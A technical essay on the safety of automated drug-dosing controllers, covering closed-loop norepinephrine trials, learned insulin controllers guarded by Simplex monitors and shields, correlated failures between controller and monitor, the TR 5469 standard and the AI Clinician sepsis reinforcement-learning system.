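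The trials provide little evidence about safe states. Desebbe and colleagues report no system errors or overrides, and Coeckelenbergh and colleagues report no controller failures. Together, the trials covered 46 patients for about two hours each, or about 92 hours. By the rule of three used earlier for CREATE, the failure rate could still be as high as one every 31 hours. At that rate, a patient who needs norepinephrine for three days could have two failures.

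Both trials also kept an investigator at hand whenever the controller was running. In the heart-surgery trial, this was Alexandre Joosten, one of the system's three creators and an author of five of the six trials in the meta-analysis. The pressure results come from automatic recordings, so bias is unlikely to explain such large differences. But an ordinary ward would not have one of the system's creators present to notice a fault early.

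### The Duke experiments

Sriram and colleagues at Duke University tested a PID controller in a computer model, on a bag of saline and in two anaesthetised pigs. The simulated patients were within 5 mmHg of the target 90% of the time after 240 simulated seconds. The saline bag settled at its target in every trial, after 37 seconds on average. Pressure was harder to control in the pigs, especially in the one that received norepinephrine.

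That pig's blood pressure first came within 5 mmHg of the target after an average of 2.25 minutes. After that, it was in range only 57% of the time, and it did not stay in range until the end of any trial. The second pig received clevidipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, and its pressure was in range 94% of the time when the controller had a single target. The comparison puts norepinephrine at a disadvantage because surgeons were removing organs from the first pig during a training exercise. It was cold and probably in shock from blood loss, which is treated mainly by giving blood.

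A pressure controller can't make that distinction. Mean pressure is roughly blood flow times vessel resistance. If bleeding cuts the flow from 5 to 3.5 litres a minute, norepinephrine can keep the pressure at 70 mmHg by raising the resistance by 43%, while the organs receive 30% less blood. When the controller in the pig experiment reached its maximum rate, the researchers raised the maximum for the next cycle. That was reasonable in an experiment on an animal that would not survive the surgery. In patient care, reaching the maximum should prompt staff to look for a cause.

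Sriram and colleagues suggest that a future system could revert to a "safe mode", such as a fixed infusion rate within set limits, with loud alarms for staff, but they did not test this. When each trial ended, they turned norepinephrine off for ten minutes to let it clear, which would be the most dangerous response for a patient who depends on the drug. A useful next experiment would disconnect the pressure signal while the controller was running and compare holding the last rate with switching to a fixed one.

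*Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* (2026) also tested a system in animals, in this case eight dogs with a condition resembling septic shock. The system adds a second vasopressor when the norepinephrine rate exceeds 1 µg per kilogram per minute. If the arterial line is damped, such a rule could give the patient two unnecessary drugs instead of one.

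### Whether staff can take over in time

Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians who adjust vasopressors by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond after pressure drops. If the pump in the first example stopped and a nurse restarted it after two minutes, the pressure would already be 59 mmHg and could fall further while the new dose took effect. Handover is therefore too slow to make stopping safe unless someone is already at the pump.

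If the controller held the rate, the same nurse would usually arrive in time. The patient whose pressure drifts down by 1 mmHg a minute would be at 68 mmHg, and even the one losing 5 mmHg a minute would be at 60 mmHg. The second patient would still be in danger, because finding and treating the bleeding takes much longer than pressing a button.

Two minutes may also be too short an estimate, because it describes staff who are adjusting the drug themselves, without the complacency that automation can cause. In the heart-surgery trial, each nurse looked after two or three patients. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses needed a median of 32 minutes to reach the target pressure with norepinephrine, even with detailed instructions. This suggests that a patient may stay outside the target range for a while after a successful handover, although the 32 minutes is not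 a takeover time.

Taking over is harder when the controller has been masking a patient's decline. Desebbe and colleagues warn that staff may miss a steadily rising norepinephrine dose, which can mean blood loss or a failing heart. An alarm when the dose doubles within an hour would bring someone to the bedside before the controller reached its limit. FDA recommends showing the dose history at handover, which is especially useful here because a nurse who sees only the current rate cannot tell whether it is the patient's usual dose or the result of a damped arterial line.

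The equipment must also let staff take over without interrupting the drug. In the heart-surgery trial, patients arrived already receiving norepinephrine through a vein in the arm. Staff reduced that infusion to zero over five minutes while the controller started its own through a central line, and they kept the first line available as a backup. The same overlap would work for a handover from the controller to staff, provided someone watched for a double dose. Staff would need a second pump already loaded with the drug, since preparing a syringe could take most of the time available.

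Researchers have rarely measured how long a takeover lasts. Felippe and colleagues want future studies to report alarm-response times, overrides and the reasons for them. A hospital could begin by measuring takeovers in a simulated ward. It would disconnect the pressure signal without warning while a nurse is busy with another patient, then time how long the mannequin goes without a suitable dose.

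## Learned insulin controllers with an independent safety monitor

An engineer can read the formula in OpenAPS or a PID controller and work out what it will do in a new situation. A neural network's dosing rule consists of thousands of numbers set during training, and reading them does not show how the network would dose a patient unlike those in its training data. Several research systems therefore put an independent monitor between the network and the pump, and some include a simpler controller that can take over.

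### How a learned controller chooses a dose

The simplest kind of learned controller imitates an existing one. AIDANET, from the University of Virginia, uses a small neural network to give nearly the same doses as the algorithm it replaces, which simulates the patient's response to possible doses. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, the network needs about 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with 3,500 for the previous version. When researchers compared the network's small automatic boluses with the original algorithm's, 99% differed by less than 0.032 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the system doses every five minutes, about three doses a day would differ by at least that much.

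Reinforcement learning doesn't need an existing controller to copy. At each step, the program receives a description of the patient's state, chooses a dose and receives a number called the reward, which is high when glucose is in range. Training adjusts the dosing rule, or policy, to make the total of future rewards as large as possible:

return = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Learning by trial and error on patients would be dangerous, so developers train the policy on a simulator or on old records. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) uses a deep Q-network, which estimates the return for each possible dose so that the program can pick the best one.

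An older design gave the learning program a narrower task. In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016) used reinforcement learning to tune a patient's daily basal rate and the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. A bad setting could still cause harm, but because the settings change once a day, a person has time to check them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. Its patient model predicts how glucose will respond to insulin, and its policy model uses those predictions to plan injections over the next seven steps, which cover one day. Training penalises doses that differ from those the clinicians gave, which keeps the policy close to ordinary practice.

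That penalty matters because the reward is the same for mildly and dangerously low glucose. Any value below 70 mg/dL gets −1, the lowest possible reward, so the policy has no more reason to avoid 30 than 65. A very high value also gets −1. The patient model is fairly imprecise too, with an average error of 38 mg/dL on the internal test data and 41 on the external data. When it predicts 100 mg/dL, a true value near 60 would not be surprising.

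### Results in patients

*Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes what the researchers call the first trial of a neural-network insulin controller. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed in a hotel and spent 20 hours on the network and 20 hours on the university's advanced conventional algorithm. Their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the conventional algorithm. The network cut the computing demand six-fold, which makes it easier to run inside a pump.

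AIDANET's pilot trial lasted longer but had only six adults, each of whom spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual commercial system. Mean glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with usual care. When patients did not announce meals, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time, and a simplified meal bolus raised this to 70.5%. They spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL.

A conference abstract, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, covers 34 adults and adolescents at three sites. Another trial, comparing three ways of using AIDANET in 40 adults, began in September 2025 and was due to finish in July 2026, according to a copy of its registry entry at Tundra Space.

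The first three of these studies probably total less than one patient-year on a learned controller. By the rule of three, even a full patient-year without a severe event would be compatible with up to three such events a year. There is far more evidence on automated insulin delivery in general. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery increased time in range by 11.74%. Nearly all of that evidence must come from conventional algorithms, so we can learn little from it about how a network behaves in rare situations.

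The evidence for RL-DITR differs in kind because a doctor approved every dose. Wang and colleagues first compared its recommendations with those of physicians for 40 past patients, using a panel of three specialists as the reference. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This comparison measured agreement with experts, and no patients received the recommended doses.

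The system then advised on 16 hospital patients for up to five days each. Doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last, time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients who enter hospital to have their insulin adjusted usually improve. When Wang and colleagues planned the trial, they expected clinicians' own adjustments to lower glucose by 45 mg/dL, the same fall they observed with the system.

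The doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the safety record reflects both the system and their checking. That checking may weaken with time. In an earlier study, bedside doctors reviewed 40 of the system's plans, then reviewed them again after working with it for at least two weeks. They adopted 77.5% the second time, a larger share than the first. The plans were apparently the same, so the doctors' judgement had changed. They may have learned to trust a good system or become less critical of it.

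A controller that needs no meal announcements also makes it harder to fall back to the basal schedule. Patients on a conventional closed loop have usually given a bolus for their last meal when this happens, but a patient using AIDANET without announcements may not have. If the controller stops just after a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit covers 10 grams, the schedule leaves the patient up to 6 units short. In addition to showing the dose history at handover, as FDA recommends, the system should therefore prompt the user to enter recent meals.

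### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify by keeping one they can verify ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. For an insulin pump, each cycle would work like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a dose.
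2. The monitor calculates the state that the patient would be in after that dose.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the patient safe from that state, the pump gives the dose.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the dose and the simple controller takes over.

The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small rover whose simple controller only brakes. The rover needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop from speed v with maximum braking a. At 0.8 metres per second and 1.6 metres per second squared, this is 0.2 metres, so the monitor must start braking while the nearest obstacle is still farther away than that.

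The formal definition covers any system. Let s be the current state, a the proposed action and f(s, a) the state at the next step. Let β(s) be the simple controller's action and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that satisfies two conditions:

- R contains no state in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

Once the state is in R, the simple controller can therefore keep it there indefinitely. The switching rule follows directly:

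if f(s, a) is not in R, reject a and switch to the simple controller

A state can be safe now without being recoverable. A rover 5 centimetres from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet.

A simple insulin controller could just stop the pump. The OpenAPS formula for eventual glucose can model this, assuming a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit. In this simplified model, eventual glucose cannot fall while the pump is off, because no new insulin arrives. If only values below 70 mg/dL count as unsafe, a state is recoverable when both current and eventual glucose are at least 70 mg/dL.

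Suppose glucose is 150 and the patient has 1 unit of insulin on board, so eventual glucose is 100. If the learned controller proposes 0.5 units, eventual glucose falls to 75 and the monitor allows the dose. A proposed dose of 0.8 units would lower eventual glucose to 60, so the monitor stops the pump. Glucose is still 150, so an ordinary low-glucose alarm would not sound.

The result depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 80 mg/dL, the permitted 0.5 units would bring it down to 30 mg/dL. A monitor that assumes 80 from the start predicts an eventual glucose of 70 mg/dL even without another dose, so it blocks any more insulin. As with the opioid pumps, a limit that suits the most sensitive patient is too strict for others.

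Under this definition, stopping the pump does not work as the simple controller if U includes ketoacidosis as well as low glucose. R is then empty for a patient with type 1 diabetes, because staying off insulin forever leads to ketoacidosis from every starting point. A usable simple controller has to stop insulin when eventual glucose is too low and return to the basal schedule once it has recovered. Such a controller is harder to prove safe because the schedule may no longer suit the patient.

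Phan and colleagues avoided this problem in their insulin experiment on simulated patients by counting only glucose below 4 mmol/L (about 72 mg/dL) as unsafe. The simple controller set insulin to zero. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network so that it would propose dangerous doses. All 1,000 test runs without a monitor reached an unrecoverable state.

They then ran the network with the monitor and retrained it whenever the simple controller was setting the doses. The monitor took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The retrained network, tested without the monitor, reached no unrecoverable state in 1,000 runs. The monitor could predict each dose's effect with the equations that generated the simulated patient, which real patients do not follow so exactly. The experiment therefore shows that switching and retraining can work when the patient model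 is right.

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off until a person enabled it again. Phan and colleagues return control to it automatically if a simulation predicts no rejected doses over the next ten steps. They argue that this rule cannot affect safety because the monitor still checks every later dose. This holds only if the monitor's information is correct. If a wrong glucose reading caused the problem, a simulation that starts from the same reading provides no new evidence, and the system resumes without any, much as the Therac-25 did. A finger-prick reading before automatic dosing resumes would be better evidence.

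### Shields and reachability checks

A shield corrects an unsafe dose instead of changing controllers. In the example above, a Simplex monitor would reject 0.8 units and stop the pump, while a shield could reduce the dose to 0.4 units and keep the learned controller in charge. The shield interrupts treatment less, but it leaves the next decision to the learned controller even if the last one was badly wrong.

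A reachability check calculates every state that could follow a dose, given the uncertainty about the patient. Either a shield or a Simplex monitor can use one. Suppose the sensor shows 200 mg/dL, the true value may be anywhere from 170 to 230, and sensitivity may be anywhere from 40 to 60 mg/dL per unit. With 1 unit on board, the largest dose d that is safe in the worst case satisfies

170 − 60 × (1 + d) = 70

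which gives about 0.67 units. A monitor that trusted the reading of 200 and a sensitivity of 50 would allow 1.6 units. The wider the uncertainty, the less freedom the learned controller has.

Monitors can save computing time by using a cruder rule. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common one, which shrinks the recoverable set by the largest possible change in the state in one step. If the largest single dose is 0.5 units, which can lower eventual glucose by 25 mg/dL, the monitor switches whenever eventual glucose is below 95 mg/dL. At 90 mg/dL, it would block a harmless dose of 0.1 units that a check of the actual dose would allow.

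This trade-off is still an active research problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that current methods either calculate reachable states during operation, which takes computing power, or use fixed safe sets, which need little computation but are overcautious. An insulin pump has minutes between decisions, so it can use a slower calculation than a drone can. Its small processor and battery are probably tighter limits than time.

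Insulin simulations show how much the choice of shield matters. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several reinforcement-learning controllers on simulated patients with and without a shield that blocked insulin according to current glucose thresholds. For type 1 diabetes, the results included:

| Controller and measure | No shield | Threshold shield |
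|---|---|---|
| CPO, low-glucose events | 12.43% | 1.83% |
| PPO-Lag, high-glucose events | 1.99% | 14.17% |
| PPO-Lag, time in range | 78.72% | 73.15% |
| PPO-Lag, overall risk index | 5.49 | 9.35 |

CPO and PPO-Lag are learning algorithms designed to stay within safety limits during training. The threshold shield prevented most glucose lows under CPO but made PPO-Lag's overall results worse, because insulin acts slowly and a dose blocked now is missing when glucose rises later. A second shield, which blocked doses based on a learned model's glucose forecasts, achieved the best results, with 86.92% of time in range and a risk index of 3.23.

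The predictive shield is attractive, but its forecasting model is another learned component that can be wrong about an unusual patient, while the simpler threshold rule is easy to verify. A reasonable compromise would be to let the predictive shield make most of the adjustments and keep a simple limit on insulin as a backup.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) handles forecast errors more explicitly, using conformal calibration. Developers measure forecast errors on data set aside for calibration and use them to set a safety margin. If glucose is forecast to be 95 mg/dL after a dose, the monitor would accept the dose with a margin of 20, because 75 is still safe, but reduce or reject it with a margin of 30, because 65 is too low. In a standard simulator of type 1 diabetes, the system cut the risk of low glucose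 by more than 60% compared with other learned and predictive controllers. The margin is reliable only if forecast errors for the new patient are about as frequent and as large as those in the calibration data.

A controller that trains behind a shield may also come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated balancing pendulum. In some training runs, they replaced every dangerous action with a safe one, and the controller learned only from the replacements. Without the shield, it produced dangerous actions in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were penalized for proposing dangerous actions produced none. If the same applies to insulin, developers should train a learned controller on the bad consequences of unsafe doses in simulation and test it with the shield switched off.

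### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller can also check for signs that its own output is unreliable. One method trains several networks separately and compares their doses. If five networks propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 units, the doses are close together. If they propose 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2, the average is almost the same, but the wide spread is a good reason for the controller to pause and return to the basal rate.

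Another method compares the patient's data with the training data and pauses the controller when they differ too much. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, warns that simple limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data. For example, a glucose of 80 and 3 units of insulin on board may each be common but rarely occur together. The sequence of readings also matters, since a single reading of 110 is ordinary but three hours at exactly 110 suggests a stuck sensor.

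Neither method detects every serious error. Networks trained on the same records can all recommend the same wrong dose, particularly if those records include no patients like the one being treated. An input detector can miss an illness that makes a patient unusually sensitive to insulin if the recorded data show no sign of it. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often fail silently by giving an incorrect answer with high confidence. Developers should therefore use these signals as extra reasons to pause and never treat their absence as proof that a dose is safe.

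A controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would interrupt treatment about three times a day. Requiring several flags in a row before interrupting would make false interruptions rarer but would let the first unsafe doses through.

### When two checks miss the same dose

Two checks protect much better than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose a learned controller proposes 10 unsafe doses in every 10,000, and its self-check catches 90% of them. One gets through. A separate monitor also catches 90% of unsafe doses, so it might seem to leave 0.1. The number that actually remains is

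unsafe doses × share the self-check misses × share of those that the monitor also misses

If the misses are independent, the last factor is 10% and the result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the monitor misses half of what the self-check missed, the result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, five times as many. At 288 doses a day, the difference looks like this:

| Checks | Unsafe doses left in 10,000 | Average time between them |
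|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3½ days |
| Self-check only | 1 | 35 days |
| Monitor with independent misses | 0.1 | 347 days |
| Monitor that misses half of the same doses | 0.5 | 69 days |
| Monitor that misses all of the same doses | 1 | 35 days |

Developers cannot distinguish the last three rows by testing each check separately, because the monitor catches 90% of all unsafe doses in each row. They have to test the monitor on the unsafe doses that the self-check missed. In this example, collecting 30 such doses would take 300,000 decisions, or almost three patient-years, and the developers would also need a way to recognise them afterwards. Simulation can produce such doses faster, but only those caused by errors that the simulator represents.

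The most obvious shared cause is the glucose sensor. If the sensor reads 40% too high for the earlier patient, who has a reading of 150 and 1 unit on board, true glucose is 107. The controller proposes 0.5 units. The monitor calculates an eventual glucose of 75 and approves, but the patient's true glucose is heading for 32. The shield would also approve the dose, the five networks would agree, and the input would look familiar. A reachability check could catch the error only if its assumed uncertainty included a sensor error this large.

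Phan and colleagues assume in their guarantee that both controllers have access to the patient's full state, but acknowledge that reconstructing it from partial measurements is prone to error. An insulin system measures glucose in one place and has to estimate nearly everything else.

A second sensor from a different manufacturer would remove much of this dependence. The monitor could use the lower of the two readings when deciding whether to allow more insulin. In the example, a true reading of 107 gives an eventual glucose of 57, so the monitor would stop the pump. But the lower reading may be the wrong one, so prolonged disagreement should lead to a finger-prick test before the patient goes too long without insulin. A cap on insulin on board, like the one in OpenAPS, is a cheaper backup. With a cap of 1.2 units, glucose would have fallen to 47 mg/dL, which is still dangerous but less extreme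 than 32.

Sharing a patient model can also cause the controller and monitor to fail together. Reinforcement learning favours doses that the model scores highly, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. If the monitor uses the same model, it will approve these doses. The monitor should at least have a separate model, built from different data and preferably with a different method.

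### Standards that separate AI from the safety function

TR 5469 gives designers a way to classify such systems. It is a technical report that extends the ideas of IEC 61508 to AI, so it does not impose requirements on medical devices. It sorts AI by how it is used, and the levels most relevant to a dosing system are:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|
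| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system | A learned monitor that blocks doses |
| A2 | Supports such a system without making automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic for the monitor's hardware |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose proposals affect how often the monitor must act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A learned controller fully separated from the monitor |

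The report also defines three technology classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I and partly cover Class II, for which developers can add further methods. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The separation therefore makes a large practical difference, because designers have no accepted method for a Class III network at levels A to C, but at level D they can apply the existing standards to any class.

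The earlier arithmetic suggests that level C often fits a monitored controller better than level D. If a new version of the network proposes 20 unsafe doses in 10,000 instead of 10, twice as many get past an unchanged monitor. An example of level C in TR 5469 is a change in how often a safety system has to act. TR 5469 accepts learning during operation only at level D, so a controller that retrains itself in use, like the one in Phan and colleagues' experiment, would need very strong separation.

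TR 5469 describes a backup built without AI, limits on the permitted actions, and redundant AI components whose outputs the system combines. A monitor may use AI, but the designers then have to justify its independence from the main system. To reduce shared failures, they can use different teams, training data, hardware and sensors. TR 5469 also warns that overly simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it just reproduces the limiter's behaviour, which removes the reason for having it.

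A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have firmer status as a technical specification in three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists the first part as "Requirements". The second part gives guidance, and its scope in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* explicitly includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry.

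In July 2026, the US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) was still a draft marked as not for implementation. An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list of lower-priority topics. The 2023 closed-loop guidance is therefore still the most relevant final document for a dosing device, although it contains little about machine learning.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer obtain clearance in advance for specified changes to an AI-enabled device. For a monitored insulin controller, such a plan should include testing the existing monitor against the updated controller's errors. If an update halves the number of unsafe doses the controller proposes but the monitor misses twice as large a share of them, patients are no safer.

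## Sepsis dosing advice and the option to give no recommendation

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs during an infection. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach in intensive care, in which doctors give intravenous fluids until more fluid brings no improvement, then start a vasopressor if the mean blood pressure is still below about 65 mmHg. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

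Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. A clinician would read each recommendation and decide what to give; the program does not control a pump. If it offered no recommendation, the patient would still receive usual care. Withholding a recommendation therefore seems an obvious safe state for advisory software, but the AI Clinician could not do this because it had a recommendation for every patient.

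### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described every step with 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. They then trained the program by reinforcement learning, with these elements:

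- **States.** A clustering method sorted the patients' measurements into 750 groups of similar cases.
- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, made 25 combinations.
- **Transitions.** The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another and ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 and one who died earned −100, with nothing in between.

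The program used these counts to estimate the return for each action in each state, and it recommends the action with the highest estimated return. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, so late deaths count nearly as much as early ones.

The program assigns a new patient to the nearest of the 750 groups, however far away it is. The five-transition rule keeps the program from recommending treatments that clinicians rarely gave, but does not check whether the new patient resembles those who received the recommended treatment. A maximum distance to the nearest group would have been a simple rule for when to give no recommendation, although it could miss unfamiliar patients whose data look ordinary.

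Four hours is also a long time for a drug as short-acting as norepinephrine. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers concede that the interval is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. The program can at best advise on the general course of treatment, and someone still has to adjust the pump between recommendations.

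### What the estimated benefit means

The researchers tested the program on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. None of these patients had received its recommendations, so the researchers had to estimate from the records what would have happened. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the program would have chosen:

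weight = product over all steps of (probability that the program gives the recorded dose / probability that clinicians give it)

If the program always chose a single dose, one disagreement with the clinicians would reduce a patient's weight in the estimate to zero. The researchers therefore treated it as choosing its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time, but a disagreement still shrinks the weight drastically. Suppose clinicians choose the program's preferred action half the time, independently at each of 14 steps. Only one patient in 16,384, or about five of the 79,073, would then receive the preferred action every time, so the estimate can depend heavily on a handful of people.

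On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the program and 56.9 for the clinicians. The program would have given less fluid on average than the clinicians did, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%.

These values are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give an approximate conversion:

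value ≈ γ^T × (100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m)

Here m is the share of patients who die and T is the number of steps. With γ at 0.99 and T at 14, roughly the average in the Boston data, the actual hospital mortality of 16.4% gives a value of 58, close to the clinicians' estimate. The program's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 1.4%, so better doses of two treatments would have to prevent more than 90% of the deaths, which is hardly believable. Komorowski and colleagues do not claim such a reduction, and stress that even a small one would save many lives, but the program's estimate is the main evidence that its choices are better than the clinicians'.

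They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. This is weak support for the recommendations, because mildly ill patients who need no vasopressor have doses that are easy to match and are likely to survive anyway.

### How a bad policy can score well

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained similar programs on 19,275 patients with sepsis. Some of these programs recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Such patients nearly always receive aggressive treatment, and many of them still die. The records therefore contain bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost no outcomes after minimal treatment, so the algorithm infers that minimal treatment may be better.

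Off-policy evaluation may then not reveal the mistake. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) illustrates this with a policy that never treats critical patients. Nearly everyone who died had received treatment, which the policy would not have given, so the evaluation gives their records almost no weight. The policy gets a high score because the evaluation then relies mostly on survivors who needed little treatment.

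Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician, found in their own model that giving no drugs usually scored better than the clinicians did. The AI Clinician's developers replied that importance sampling had evaluated the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that their own program could not have benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. This makes it unlikely that the program simply learned to withhold treatment. But the developers also concede that the method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors, and a program can end up being scored on healthier patients in less obvious ways than by withholding drugs.

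The attempted replication used a different model and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The developers' stronger objection is that these data could not show when to start either treatment.

The developers also simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the clinicians' own policy. The model predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. It therefore reproduces average outcomes under the treatment patients actually received, but this is little evidence that it would be accurate for a different treatment.

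Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from different random starting points and found that, with 100 groups, the new programs agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Comparing several versions of the program, as with the insulin networks, would show which recommendations to defer.

The other problem arose when the only treatment a program could recommend was a breathing tube. It recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians used it, apparently because it detected that patients needed help but could recommend nothing else. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors. The AI Clinician has more options, but they don't include the blood and surgery that a bleeding patient may need. A program that cannot reject all its options may recommend more vasopressor for such a patient.

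### Four hazardous decisions

The system in the 2018 paper optimised survival without treating any dose as unacceptable. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined unacceptable doses in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They followed AMLAS, a method for tracing hazards of a whole system to requirements for its machine-learning parts. Because experts do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, the team used clinical opinion and the literature to describe decisions that were probably wrong. These scenarios covered giving too much or too little of each treatment, and expert clinicians refined them over several rounds.

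| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 54% of 29,089 decision points |
| B | Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C | Mean pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
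| D | Mean pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37% of 9,409 |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Doctors use it as a rough sign of how full the circulation is, though Festor and colleagues call it a poor one.

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a value chosen by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original program recommended 20,079, or 6.6% fewer than the clinicians, and the retrained program recommended 18,929, or 12% fewer. The retrained program also recommended low doses of vasopressor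 more often, probably to treat low blood pressure that the original had left untreated.

The penalty removed only 1,150 of the program's 20,079 hazardous recommendations. Penalizing a decision during training makes the program less likely to choose it but does not forbid it. The four scenarios are defined by simple rules about measured values, so an independent monitor could check every recommendation against them and block the remaining 18,929.

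After the software blocks a recommendation, its next step should depend on the scenario. In scenarios B and D, the hazard is an excessive dose, and withholding the recommendation at least avoids encouraging it. In A and C, the hazard is untreated low blood pressure. If the monitor blocks the advice and displays nothing, the patient remains untreated, so the software has to alert someone.

The comparison with clinicians probably makes the program look better than it is. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and low lactate, a sign of adequate circulation, and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data. The statistical test also treats decision points as independent, although many come from the same patient.

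The paper's estimates of overall benefit are even less reliable. Off-policy evaluation scored the original program at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the clinicians at 0. If the paper kept the original scale, a score of 0 means that half the patients died, but 90-day mortality in the 2018 study's Boston data was 18.9%. The counts of hazardous recommendations do not depend on these scores and are much more useful.

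### When to start vasopressin

A later reinforcement-learning study, OVISS, examined the narrower question of when a patient already receiving norepinephrine should also get vasopressin, a second vasopressor. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned strategy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, while clinicians had waited until 0.37. Guidelines suggest starting it at about 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min.

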